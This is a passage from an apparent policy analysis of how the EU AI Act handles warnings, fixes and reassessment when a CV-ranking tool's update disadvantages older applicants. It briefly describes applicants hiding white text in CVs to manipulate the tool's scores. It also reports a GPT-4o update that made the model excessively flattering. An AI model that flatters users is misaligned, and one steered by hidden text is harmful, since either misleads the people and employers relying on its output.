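An incident office could still help by combining data. Some of the 100 employers that run the tool on their own servers may refuse to send figures to the provider, but might trust an office that cannot fine them. If all 100 sent the office weekly totals by age group, it would have data on 3,500 older applicants in the first week, enough for the strict test that rarely gives false alarms.

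Protecting the reporter is also harder when the reporter is a company. NASA can remove a pilot's name and still publish the type of aircraft, since thousands of pilots fly it. A useful report about the CV tool has to name the product, which also identifies the provider. The office could hide which employer or engineer reported the problem, but it could rarely hide which company made the tool.

A waiver of penalties would be harder to justify too. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, so they have a strong reason to avoid repeating a mistake. The provider of a recruitment tool does not share the harm to applicants when its software fails. If it could escape any fine by reporting within ten days, it might spend less on testing. A reasonable compromise would protect individuals and reports of near misses but leave serious incidents with the authorities, which need to be able to order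 a fix. Applicants should also keep their right to sue.

Many people object that Europe does not have enough experts for another office, and staffing figures support this objection. An incident office that recruited ten people from an AI safety unit of 40 would take a quarter of the unit's staff. Companies may already have to report one event under several laws, and authorities would have to deal with another organisation. The office might also learn of a dangerous fault and, because it had promised confidentiality, tell the regulator too late.

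Some of this duplication is avoidable. Serious incidents could still go to the market surveillance authority, which already has to notify the Commission, and the office could work from those notifications. Only near misses and voluntary data, which the Act does not currently require anyone to report, would go straight to the office. If the office learned of a dangerous fault, it could tell the regulator about the product and the fault but withhold the reporter's name.

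The EU could also keep learning from incidents separate from punishment without creating a new agency. Its aviation rules, in Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, let a country's aviation regulator collect reports itself. But member states must generally not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because someone reported it. This protection doesn't cover gross negligence or deliberate breaches. This approach costs less than a new office, but people have to trust the regulator's investigators to respect the limit, and American pilots in 1975 did not have that trust.

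The AI Office already does some of this analysis. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 meeting at which the Office presented a review of technological developments, including incidents. It also reports that the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU, so the Commission's own information was evidently incomplete. A small team in the Office with access to every national notification could make that information more complete. It could not offer people who report incidents the independence that NASA does, because the Office also imposes fines.

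An EU body that understands the technology but does not enforce the AI Act, such as the Commission's Joint Research Centre or the cybersecurity agency ENISA, would be better placed to receive confidential reports. ENISA would also run the Commission's proposed single entry point for other incident reports. A pilot limited to hospitals and recruitment could show whether people submit enough reports to justify the staff. The pilot would not be worthwhile if it delayed appointing market surveillance authorities, because an incident office could find the fault in the CV tool but could not order the provider to remove it.

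## How does a warning reach other organisations that use the same system?

An incident report goes to an authority, but employers still using the faulty version need the information sooner. Suppose employer A runs the old and new versions of the CV-ranking tool on the same CVs and discovers the age gap. Employer B, in another country, has installed the same update on its own servers. The AI Act does not require A to tell B, and A may not know that B uses the tool, so B depends on others to pass on the warning. The table, based on Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, shows what the Act requires of each of them.

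| Source of the warning | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | Tell the provider or distributor, and the authority | Telling other employers |
| Provider | Inform distributors and, "where applicable", deployers | Contents, language and proof of receipt |
| Importer | Report a risky system to the provider, its representative and the authorities | Telling customers |
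| Distributor | Make sure someone corrects a non-compliant system it has supplied, and report risks to the provider or importer and the authorities | Passing on the provider's notice |
| Authority | Tell the Commission and other member states if the non-compliance crosses borders | Warning deployers or the public |
| EU database | The provider keeps the system's entry up to date | Describing the fault |

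### The provider's notice

If a provider has reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act, Article 20(1) requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and to inform the distributors and, "where applicable", the deployers. The article does not define "where applicable". The phrase probably covers any deployer with an affected system, but a provider that sells only through resellers could argue that it only has to tell the resellers.

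The article also does not say what the notice must contain, so a one-line email asking customers to install a new version might satisfy it. B would then install the fix without learning that it had wrongly turned applicants away for two weeks.

A more serious gap is that the duty depends on non-compliance rather than danger. If the provider successfully argued that the four-fifths limit makes its tool compliant, Article 20(1) would not require it to warn anyone. Article 20(2) covers systems that present a risk, but it only requires the provider to inform the authorities and any notified body, and to investigate with the deployer that reported the problem. A would take part in the investigation while B knew nothing about it. An authority could still order a correction under Article 82, but that would probably take weeks.

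Most providers would probably warn their customers anyway, because they want to keep them and may be liable to them. Article 17 also requires the quality management system to cover communication with customers. A provider could use that part of the system to promise to warn customers whenever it confirms a risk, even if it does not accept that it has broken a rule.

### Resellers between provider and user

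Suppose 30 of the 100 employers that run the tool themselves bought it from a reseller. The provider must inform the reseller, but Article 24 does not expressly require the reseller to forward the notice. Each day that the reseller does not forward it, six more older applicants lose a place. The reseller must still make sure that someone corrects a non-compliant system, which is hard to do without contacting the customers. Neither Article 23 nor Article 24 requires importers or distributors to keep a customer list.

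If the reseller sells the tool under its own name, Article 25 makes the reseller the provider, and it must warn its customers itself. The original provider must cooperate, including by telling the reseller about known limitations and failure modes. A public warning under the original name would be of little use to B, which knows the product by another name.

### When a warned employer must stop using the tool

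Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may result in a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, which covers only harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A notice about a badly aligned button therefore doesn't oblige B to stop using the tool, but a confirmed notice that it leaves out one in five of the older applicants it used to shortlist probably does.

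B must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, even if the provider sent the warning. Under a literal reading, one notice to 300 employers could produce 300 further notifications about the same fault. The Commission could avoid this in its final guidance by letting employers refer to the provider's report.

The Act does not state when a suspension ends. The duty to suspend concerns use "in accordance with the instructions", so a provider can help by changing them, for example by telling employers to return to the old version. If that removes the risk, B can reasonably start using the tool again.

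Stopping is fairly safe for B, whose recruiters can read the CVs themselves. But a hospital that switches off a sepsis model because it misses cases in one group of patients also loses the alerts for all other patients. Article 26(5) has no exception for this situation. The hospital could argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it would need more information than most warnings contain.

### What authorities can tell employers and the public

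Authorities have the powers they need to reach B. Under the EU's market surveillance law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), they can demand details of a product's supply chain and distribution network. Article 16 lets them order a company to alert end users at risk, in the languages each country chooses, but only if the product is dangerous in certain conditions or to certain end users. A fault limited to one version of the tool should qualify. The end users here are the employers, so the alert would not have to go to the applicants.

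Before issuing an order, the authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. At 60 lost places a day, 840 more older applicants would lose a place in those two weeks if the update stayed in use everywhere. In urgent cases the authority can issue the order first and hear the company afterwards, and it would have good grounds to do so here.

Article 17 of the same regulation requires authorities to publish information they consider relevant to protecting end users, while respecting commercial secrecy. The confidentiality duties in Article 78 of the AI Act also cover source code and continuing investigations, but Article 78(4) says these duties do not affect authorities' rights and duties to circulate warnings. Authorities can name the product, the version and the fault without revealing how the model works. They should be more careful with the provider's customer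 list, which they can use to contact employers without publishing it.

Confidentiality is therefore a weak reason for withholding a warning about a recruitment tool, but a stronger reason with police and migration systems, where authorities must consult the deployer and the authority that supplied the information before disclosing certain confidential material.

The AI Office must publish its final decisions on non-compliance and binding commitments, including the names of the companies. Employers could learn from them, but the decisions come at the end of a case, long after a warning would have been useful.

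### What the EU database shows

The EU database covers Annex III systems. Its public entries include the provider, the product's trade name, the countries where it is available, and its status (on the market or in service, no longer so, or recalled). The database has no required field for incidents or affected versions. If the provider corrected the CV tool without recalling it, the status could stay the same.

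The entry can still carry a warning indirectly. It contains the instructions for use, which the provider must keep up to date, and an optional link to further information. The public part should be machine-readable, so an employers' association could check it every night and email its members when an entry changes.

Nobody can use the database to find all the employers at risk, because only deployers that are public authorities have to register. If 40 city councils used the tool, a regulator could look them up and call them. To find 300 private employers, it would have to ask the provider and any resellers.

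### How medical device makers warn hospitals

Medical device law has a much more detailed procedure. When a manufacturer takes action to reduce the risk of a serious incident with a device already in use, the Medical Device Regulation requires it to send users a "field safety notice" without delay. The notice must identify the affected devices, describe the malfunction and its dangers without understating them, and list the actions users must take. Except in urgent cases, the manufacturer first submits a draft to the authority for comment.

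The EU's template comes with a reply form, so the manufacturer can see which hospitals have not answered and call them. The regulation also requires companies to be able to identify the health institutions they supplied directly. These two measures address the main weaknesses of Article 20, and a provider of recruitment software could copy both without a change in the law.

Field safety notices have limits too. A notice can reach a hospital's purchasing department without reaching the ward. It also covers only action the manufacturer has already decided to take, so a hospital may hear nothing while the manufacturer is still unsure whether there is a problem.

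### Safety Gate and the market surveillance database

Safety Gate is the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products. National authorities use it to tell each other about a product and the action they have taken, and the public can read the alerts. *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026) reports 4,671 alerts in 2025, the most since the system started in 2003, and 5,794 follow-up actions by authorities.

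Safety Gate covers 30 countries but has only about five follow-ups for every four alerts. Many products are never sold in most of those countries, so the low number does not prove that alerts are neglected. But dangerous products do stay on sale after an alert. In 2025, the Commission's web crawler found more than 20,800 products online that were already listed in Safety Gate.

Safety Gate is better suited to warnings about an AI toy than about a CV-ranking tool. Cosmetics, toys and electrical appliances made up 63% of the most frequently reported products, and the list of risks that alerts cover includes health, safety, the environment, energy resources and property, but not fundamental rights. Article 73(11) of the AI Act applies the rules for RAPEX, the older name for Safety Gate, to authorities' notifications of serious incidents. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)346*, which reproduces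 part of the 2021 proposal for the current product safety law, notes that authorities already used RAPEX for products under harmonised EU rules. Authorities therefore have a legal route for these notifications, but the Commission would have to adapt the system to describe discrimination.

Authorities share a second database, ICSMS. The consolidated regulation on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's official law website, requires them to enter test reports, companies' corrective actions and certain other measures for products they have checked in depth. An authority in B's country could find A's case there and contact local employers. B can see only the public part, where the Commission must provide "key information for end-users".

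The two databases overlap. A paper published on the Dutch official publications site, Officiële Bekendmakingen, calls for better coordination between them and less duplication. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), the Commission planned to propose new market surveillance rules in the third quarter of 2026. Adding fundamental rights to the alert categories would be a small and clearly useful change.

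### How cybersecurity warnings travel

Unlike the other channels, cybersecurity has solved the problem of warning users whom nobody can list. Since 1999, the CVE programme has given each publicly known software flaw its own number. Software makers publish notices that state the number, the affected versions and the remedy. A company's scanning program compares these notices with the software installed on the company's computers, so B can find out that it is affected even if the software maker has never heard of B.

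National response teams (CSIRTs) also circulate warnings, and many industries have their own sharing groups. Banks and hospitals use these groups to exchange technical details, with a colour code that shows how widely members may share each message. A similar group for recruitment software would let A warn B directly, unless their contracts forbid customers from publishing test results.

The newest channel is the reporting platform under the Cyber Resilience Act, which opened on 11 September 2026, the day the law's reporting duties began. Manufacturers use it to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, as ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes the steps:

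1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, the manufacturer sends an early warning to the response team in the country of its main establishment.
2. That team forwards it to the teams in other countries where the product is available. ENISA normally receives it at the same time.
3. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, the manufacturer sends a fuller notification with a first assessment.
4. The final report follows within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available, or, for a severe incident, a month after the 72-hour notification.

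The first response team can delay forwarding a report for justified cybersecurity reasons, and the European Commission adopted detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025.

The platform opened on time, but some of the preparation came late. The Commission published its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July, and ENISA released the list of response teams only a week before the launch, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. The first version works only in English. Manufacturers must type each report into a web form because the platform cannot yet receive reports directly from their software. It does not yet accept voluntary reports, including reports of near misses, and ENISA has not set a date for them. There appear to be no public figures on how many reports the platform has received or how fast the teams forward them, so it is too early to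 judge whether it speeds up warnings.

These reports go to response teams, not to B. The Cyber Resilience Act separately requires the manufacturer to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer fails to do so in time, the response teams can inform users. This arrangement is a better model for AI than the platform, because it lets someone else warn users if the manufacturer doesn't. It would not help with the age gap, which is neither a vulnerability nor a security incident.

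### Public collections of AI incidents

B could also search for the tool in a public collection of AI failures. The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs, passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Anyone can submit a case, editors review it, and most entries rely on news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that uses software to find and classify news articles about AI incidents and hazards.

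Both collections are skewed towards failures that journalists can see and explain, such as a chatbot's dangerous advice or a fake video of a politician. Well-known companies and countries with a large English-language press are likely to be overrepresented. As with NASA's aviation reports, a rise in entries does not prove that failures have become more common. A drop from 20% to 16% at 300 employers would probably never appear in either collection unless someone sued or leaked it. Even then, B would rarely learn from a news story which version was affected.

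The OECD published a common framework for incident reports in February 2025, with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. The European Commission wants its reporting rules to align with this framework and with the OECD's AI incident monitor. A common format would let authorities compare a Spanish report with a Canadian one. The framework records what happened so that governments can learn from it, but it includes no instructions for organisations that use the system, such as recruiters, on what to do next.

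### A draft warning for the CV-ranking tool

B needs to know whether it has the faulty version, what goes wrong and what to do until a fix arrives. Suppose the provider released version 4.2 on Monday 6 March 2028 and confirmed the gap that Friday. It could send this notice the same day:

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference | Notice 2028-01, first version, 10 March 2028 |
| Affected versions | Version 4.2, released on 6 March, including copies sold under other names. Version 4.1 is not affected. The version number is at the bottom of every shortlist. |
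| Fault | The tool shortlists about 16% of applicants over 50, down from 20%. The rate for younger applicants is still 20%. |
| Conditions | We found the fault in data from 200 employers that use our servers. Assume that it also affects version 4.2 on your own servers. |
| Certainty | We confirmed the fault by running both versions on the same CVs. We do not yet know the cause. |
| What to do now | Stop using shortlists from version 4.2. Return to version 4.1 or read all the CVs yourself. Do not add points for age. |
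| Past decisions | Keep all CVs and logs since 6 March. Run those CVs through version 4.1 and reconsider anyone who gains a place before you fill the job. |
| Next step | Confirm receipt by 13 March. Resellers must forward this notice today. We will send an update by 15 March, even if we have not found the cause. |

The item on past decisions is easy to forget because a fix only helps people who apply later. By Friday, an employer with five older applicants a day has rejected about 17 of them, few enough to check by hand. After three weeks there would be almost 90, and some of the jobs would no longer be open. The AI Act does not require anyone to tell the rejected applicants about the fault, so they depend on B to check its past decisions.

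If the fault came from another company's general-purpose model, the notice should name that model too, since other recruitment tools may use it.

### How early to warn

If a provider delayed the warning from day 4 to day 19 so that it could first understand the cause, about 300 more older applicants would lose a place at the 100 employers with their own servers. This would happen even if the provider had immediately restored the old version for everyone else.

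False alarms also do harm, because employers will stop reading the warnings if they receive one every month and most are wrong. But a single false alarm about this tool adds little work. An employer that receives ten applications a day and spends two minutes on each CV needs 20 extra minutes a day. The provider should therefore warn employers as soon as the strict test detects a gap and a rerun with the old version confirms it. A hospital would need stronger evidence before switching off a system that also saves lives.

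Publicity is more dangerous when someone can exploit the fault. Suppose applicants could raise their score by hiding white text in their CVs. A public notice explaining the trick would teach it to every reader. The provider should first tell employers privately how to filter out hidden text, and publish the details once most of them have installed a fix. Similarly, security researchers often give a software maker 90 days' notice before they publish.

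That delay makes no sense for the age gap, because no applicant can use the information to cheat. Fear of lawsuits or bad press doesn't justify keeping employers uninformed either. The provider should send the notice directly to every customer it knows and publish it the same day, so that B can find it even if the reseller never forwards the email.

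## How does a fix reach systems already in use?

Employer B has received the provider's notice and stopped using version 4.2 of the CV-ranking tool. B still needs a working version, and somebody has to install it on B's own servers. The AI Act requires the provider to correct the tool, but does not expressly require B to install the correction.

### Types of correction

Corrections range from adding a sentence to the instructions to taking the system out of service everywhere. Article 3, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, defines the two most drastic corrections, withdrawal and recall. A withdrawal stops the supply of a system to new customers. A recall means that systems customers already have are returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled.

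| Correction | What it would mean for the CV tool | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Recruiters also read the CVs that the tool ranks low | Busy recruiters may not do it |
| New threshold | The tool shortlists everyone above a lower score | Younger applicants gain places too |
| Filter | Extra software sends certain CVs straight to a recruiter | It catches only problems that someone has anticipated |
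| Return to an earlier version | Employers reinstall version 4.1 | They lose anything useful in 4.2, including security fixes |
| Retrained model | The provider trains and tests version 4.3 | It takes weeks and may cause new faults |
| Disabling | The provider or employer switches off the ranking | Recruiters have to read every CV |
| Withdrawal | No new employer receives 4.2 | Existing customers keep it |
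| Recall | Every employer takes 4.2 out of service | Someone has to reach every employer |

The provider can set a new threshold quickly, but that would not fix this fault. If it lowered the required score until 20% of older applicants passed, more than 20% of younger applicants would pass. Lowering the score only for people over 50 would equalise the rates, but it would treat applicants differently because of their age, which EU law allows only with a good justification.

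Returning to version 4.1 is the better first step, because the provider already knows how that version performs. The provider can then retrain the model without hurrying. If retraining took 30 days and the provider left version 4.2 in use during that time, the 300 employers would wrongly reject another 1,800 older applicants.

### What the Act requires of providers and employers

Under Article 20, the provider must act "immediately" but can choose an appropriate correction. The article does not specify whether the provider has done enough once it publishes a fix, or only once employers install it. The wording favours the stricter reading, because the provider must bring "that system" into conformity and B's copy stays faulty until B changes it. But the provider cannot install the fix on B's servers itself. If B never replies, the provider can only try to disable or recall the tool.

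Article 13(3)(e) requires the instructions for use to state the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs, including software updates and how often they are necessary. This indirectly binds employers, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to ensure they use the system according to its instructions. If the instructions require employers to install safety fixes within five days, an employer that waits a month is arguably in breach.

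The employer could reply that maintenance is different from use, or that it never agreed to instructions the provider changed after the sale. A careful provider would therefore put the five-day limit in the original instructions and in the contract. Even if either argument succeeds, an employer that refuses the fix must stop using a version it has reason to think presents a risk.

The Act also sets no minimum period for supporting old versions. A provider could give its tool an expected lifetime of two years, but Article 20 has no end date, so the provider could not ignore a fault in a version it had stopped supporting. It could still recall that version instead of repairing it, and leave customers to buy a newer one. If the provider goes bankrupt, nobody has to write a fix, although member states must have rules for keeping its documentation available to authorities.

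### Preserving evidence before changing the system

A provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate and correct it without delay. But under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance warns against updating or replacing the components involved, overwriting data sets, and modifying logs or decision-making algorithms. Almost any repair of the CV tool involves at least one of these changes.

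This appears to conflict with the duty to correct the tool immediately. If the provider left 4.2 running for a week so that an authority could examine it, 420 more older applicants would lose a place.

The conflict is limited because the provider has to inform the authorities but does not need their permission. It can tell them it is about to restore version 4.1 and restore it a few minutes later. On a narrow reading, the restriction covers only changes made as part of an investigation, so a pure repair would fall outside it. But the examples in the draft guidance suggest a wider reading, and sending a short message takes the provider little effort.

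The provider should also keep an exact copy of version 4.2 so that investigators can run it later. Besides the model, they need its settings, the program that extracts text from the CVs, a sample of CVs with the scores they received, and the logs. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, lets them check that nobody has changed the copy since it was made.

Part of this evidence is on the servers of the 100 employers that run the tool themselves. Article 73(6) restricts the provider, and applies to an employer only if the employer has to take over the reporting. B could therefore innocently destroy evidence by deleting 4.2 when it reinstalls 4.1. The provider can prevent this by making the installer save the old settings and logs first. Because the saved files contain personal data, only the investigators should have access to them, and B should delete them when the case is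 over.

Copies are less useful for a system that keeps learning while in use, because its state on the day of the incident disappears unless the provider saves it regularly.

### Who installs the fix

| Form of delivery | Who controls installation | How the provider can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the provider | The provider | Its own logs |
| On the deployer's servers | The deployer's IT staff | An automatic version report or a reply from the deployer |
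| Embedded in a device | The manufacturer, a technician or the device's owner | A record for each serial number |
| Openly released model | Whoever has a copy | Usually not possible |

The provider can restore version 4.1 for the 200 hosted employers in minutes, and it can check in its logs which version produced each ranking. Because the provider hosts the system, it was also able to give all 200 employers the faulty update at once.

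B decides whether to install the fix on its own servers. The tool could automatically send its version number to the provider, but many companies block such connections for security reasons. The provider then has to rely on B to say whether it has updated, and B may have updated three of its four servers and forgotten the fourth. A recent shortlist from each server is better proof, because the tool prints its version number at the bottom of every shortlist.

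Devices are harder to update because someone may have to take them out of use first. A hospital cannot update a patient monitor while a patient depends on it. Serial numbers let the manufacturer record which devices have been updated, but a monitor that was in storage at the time can return to the ward with the old software.

Openly released models are the hardest to fix. The provider can publish a corrected version and delete the old one from its website, but anyone who has downloaded the old one can keep using it or pass it on. Article 2(12) does not exempt open-source systems released as high-risk, so Article 20 still applies to their providers, even though they may be unable to carry out a full recall. Download figures do not show how many copies are in use. The provider can add a check that warns users when their version is outdated, but users can remove the check.

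### How a fix can cause another fault

Engineers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work. Regressions are particularly hard to predict in machine learning, because retraining adjusts many numbers that the model uses for all its inputs. Version 4.3 might restore older applicants' places by giving less weight to recent job titles, but this might also lower the ranking of people who have just changed careers.

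Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured changes of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The June version was more cautious, answering 5% of a set of sensitive questions, down from 21%. But its accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed, so the study cannot show that the extra caution caused the loss. Whatever the cause, the change would have been a problem for a customer that relied on the model for arithmetic.

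Testing helps only if it covers the behaviour that gets worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. The company's standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, but its release checks did not measure flattery. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days after the release.

The provider of the CV tool can run versions 4.1 and 4.3 on a week of CVs from the hosted employers, if it is allowed to use them. These include 7,000 from people over 50. The two versions could each shortlist 1,400 of these people but disagree about hundreds of them, so the provider should check who gained or lost a place as well as comparing the totals. It should also check whether those people have something in common, such as a career break. Finally, the provider should add the CVs that exposed the fault in 4.2 to its permanent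 tests, to catch the fault if a later version brings it back.

It can then release 4.3 in stages, perhaps to ten employers first, then to 50, then to everyone. The gradual release doesn't harm older applicants while the other employers are using 4.1. If there were no working earlier version, 40 older applicants would lose a place for each day of delay at the hosted employers alone.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without releasing it in stages, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start properly to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. A way to restore the old version therefore has to work even when the new version does not start.

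### What delay costs

The 100 employers with their own servers wrongly reject 20 older applicants a day. Suppose they all keep using 4.2 until they install the fix, and half of the remaining employers install it every 30 days. The number of further wrongful rejections is the daily number multiplied by the 30 days and divided by the natural logarithm of 2:

20 × 30 / ln 2 ≈ 870

| Time for half of the remaining installations to update | Further wrongful rejections | Time until one faulty installation remains |
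|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 1,590 | About a year |
| 30 days | 870 | 200 days |
| 5 days | 145 | 33 days |
| Half a day | 14 | 3 to 4 days |

Data on security patches suggest that the slower rows are realistic. In its 2024 report on data breaches, the US telecoms company Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Its 2025 report looked at flaws in equipment that connects company networks to the internet. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of them during the year, with a median time of 32 days.

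The formula assumes that everyone updates eventually, which the 2025 figure makes doubtful. If ten employers never installed the fix, they alone would wrongly reject about 730 older applicants a year. But employers that follow the notice and stop using 4.2 cause no further harm while they wait for the fix. If half the employers did so on the first day, the 870 would fall to about 435.

Employers also have a sensible reason to be slow to install updates, since an update caused the fault. If half of the employers still without version 4.2 had installed it every 30 days, only about nine of the 100 would have had it when the provider confirmed the fault on the fourth day. The best policy is to install new features slowly and safety fixes quickly. Employers can do this only if the provider supplies the fix separately from other changes, such as a redesigned menu or a new ranking model.

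Car recalls show that many products stay unrepaired even after a safety warning. In the United States, dealers have typically repaired about two-thirds to three-quarters of recalled cars, and a smaller share of older ones. Sending software to the car avoids the trip to a garage, but an installed update may not fix the problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars and sent them new software because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Four months later, after further crashes involving cars that had received the update, the US road safety regulator began investigating whether it was adequate.

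### Update duties in cybersecurity law

The Cyber Resilience Act has many of the rules on updates that the AI Act lacks. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission. They cover the copy of the CV tool on B's servers but probably not the hosted version. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's guidance, the law covers software that a customer installs but normally not software that a customer only reaches through a web browser. Leaving out the hosted version is less of a problem because the provider can update it itself.

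The EU Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. They must tell buyers when this support will end. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. A manufacturer that is closing down must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users.

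Springlex's *Annex I Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2024) requires security updates to install automatically by default, where applicable, and lets users postpone them or opt out. The updates must be free unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a tailor-made product. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also keep them separate from updates that change a product's functions, so that an employer, for example, can fix a security flaw without accepting a new ranking model.

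As an exception, manufacturers that release a substantially modified version may fix security flaws only in the latest version, as long as users of older ones can move to it free of charge and without extra costs for adapting their systems. An employer that had stayed on an old version because it distrusted the new ranking model might then have to accept that model to get the security fix.

Manufacturers must keep testing their products throughout the support period. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that, under the Commission's guidance, they must regularly check whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different tests, not just repeat the same ones. Makers of recruitment tools would be wise to apply the same principle when testing for bias.

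These rules, like the law's reporting duties, do not cover the age gap. But hidden text that raises an applicant's score might qualify as a vulnerability, which the law defines as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Copying the rules on support periods, separate updates and automatic installation into the AI Act would be a modest change, and it would help most with software that deployers run themselves.

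### Liability for missing updates

The revised Product Liability Directive gives providers a financial reason to supply fixes. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, a summary of the original proposal, explains that software counts as a product and that a lack of updates under the manufacturer's control can count as a defect. People harmed by a defective product do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), and it covers products released after that date.

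A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the cause was a software update within its control, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Control, as defined on EUR-Lex, includes another company's updates if the manufacturer authorises them. Prighter's *Recital 31*, which reproduces part of the Cyber Resilience Act, also links missing security updates to liability.

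The directive does not itself require anyone to write an update. A manufacturer that supplied one may avoid liability if the owner failed to install it, so providers have good reason to record who received each fix and when.

These rules would help a patient injured because a hospital's software missed a sepsis case. An older applicant whom the CV tool wrongly rejected would have to rely on discrimination law instead, usually against the employer, because the directive covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not discrimination on its own.

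### Software updates in vehicles

Cars are outside most of the AI Act and have their own rules for updates. UN Regulation No 156, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. They must be able to identify the vehicles that need an update and check that the update is compatible with them. If an update sent over the air fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The driver must also be told about the update beforehand and whether it succeeded afterwards.

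This is close to what the CV tool needs, although the regulation does not require owners to accept an update. National law can require it. In Germany, authorities can ban a car from the road if its owner ignores a mandatory recall, and they banned some Volkswagen diesels whose owners had not installed the software that corrected their emissions.

### Mandatory fixes in aviation

Aviation regulators go further and can forbid anyone to fly an aircraft until a known safety problem has been fixed. They do this through binding orders called airworthiness directives. A recent case closely resembles that of the CV tool because the fault came from an update.

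On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, attributes this to a susceptibility that a software update had introduced into an onboard computer. On 28 November it issued an emergency directive, which *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) later replaced. Airlines had to install the earlier software version before the next flight and could not put the faulty one back. Most planes needed only new software. ch-aviation (2025), an aviation news service, reported that the software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, but that some older planes needed new hardware.

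Runway Girl Network's *Airlines move with speed to meet required A320 Family software fix* (2025) reports that many airlines finished applying the fix before the deadline at the end of 29 November. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed it, according to Airbus (2025). At roughly this pace, shown in the last row of the table above, the CV tool would wrongly reject about 14 more people instead of 870.

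EASA acted before it was certain of the cause, on a preliminary assessment that the computer was a "possible contributing factor". To allow for practical problems, it let airlines fly a plane without passengers for up to three flights to reach a workshop, and let them propose another way of complying. EASA consulted the industry in April 2026, after the emergency, and the new directive in July also accepted other safe versions of the computer.

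The AI Act has no equivalent order that covers every user of a system. Article 79 lets an authority order "the relevant operator" to correct a non-compliant system, and Article 3(8) counts deployers as operators, so an authority could probably address an order to B. But it would first have to find B, without anything like the aircraft register and maintenance records that aviation authorities can consult.

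Compulsory updates are also risky, since a bad one would reach every user at once. The A320 order was relatively safe because it restored a version that airlines had already flown. Forcing 300 employers to install a newly retrained model within a day would be much riskier. An authority could instead ban version 4.2 in its country after a set date and let each employer choose between version 4.1, a tested replacement and having people read the CVs. For a hospital, the order could allow limited use under extra supervision, much as EASA allowed flights without passengers.

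## When does a fix need a new conformity assessment?

Restoring version 4.1 of the CV-ranking tool stops the harm, but the provider wants to release a repaired version 4.3. If the repair is a "substantial modification", Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, even if the provider supplies 4.3 only to employers that already have the tool. If the repair is not a substantial modification, the provider can release 4.3 as soon as it finishes its own tests.

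The provider of a recruitment tool would carry out the new assessment itself, as it did the first, and this might take days or weeks. Software that reads medical scans may have to go back to a notified body, which could take months.

### The test for a substantial modification

The definition in Article 3(23), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, comes down to four questions:

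1. Did the system change after its release? If not, the first assessment covers it.
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, it does not need a new one.
3. Does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy? If so, the modification is substantial.
4. Does the change modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system? If so, the modification is also substantial.

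The word "affect" is the hardest to interpret. Version 4.3 is meant to affect compliance, by giving older applicants their places back. Read literally, the word would therefore require a new assessment for every repair the provider had not planned. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page supports this reading, because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example.

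But the recital also refers to the usual meaning of the term in EU product law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the test in the Commission's general guide to product rules is whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or increases the risk. The guide treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. A repair that only reduces a risk would pass that test.

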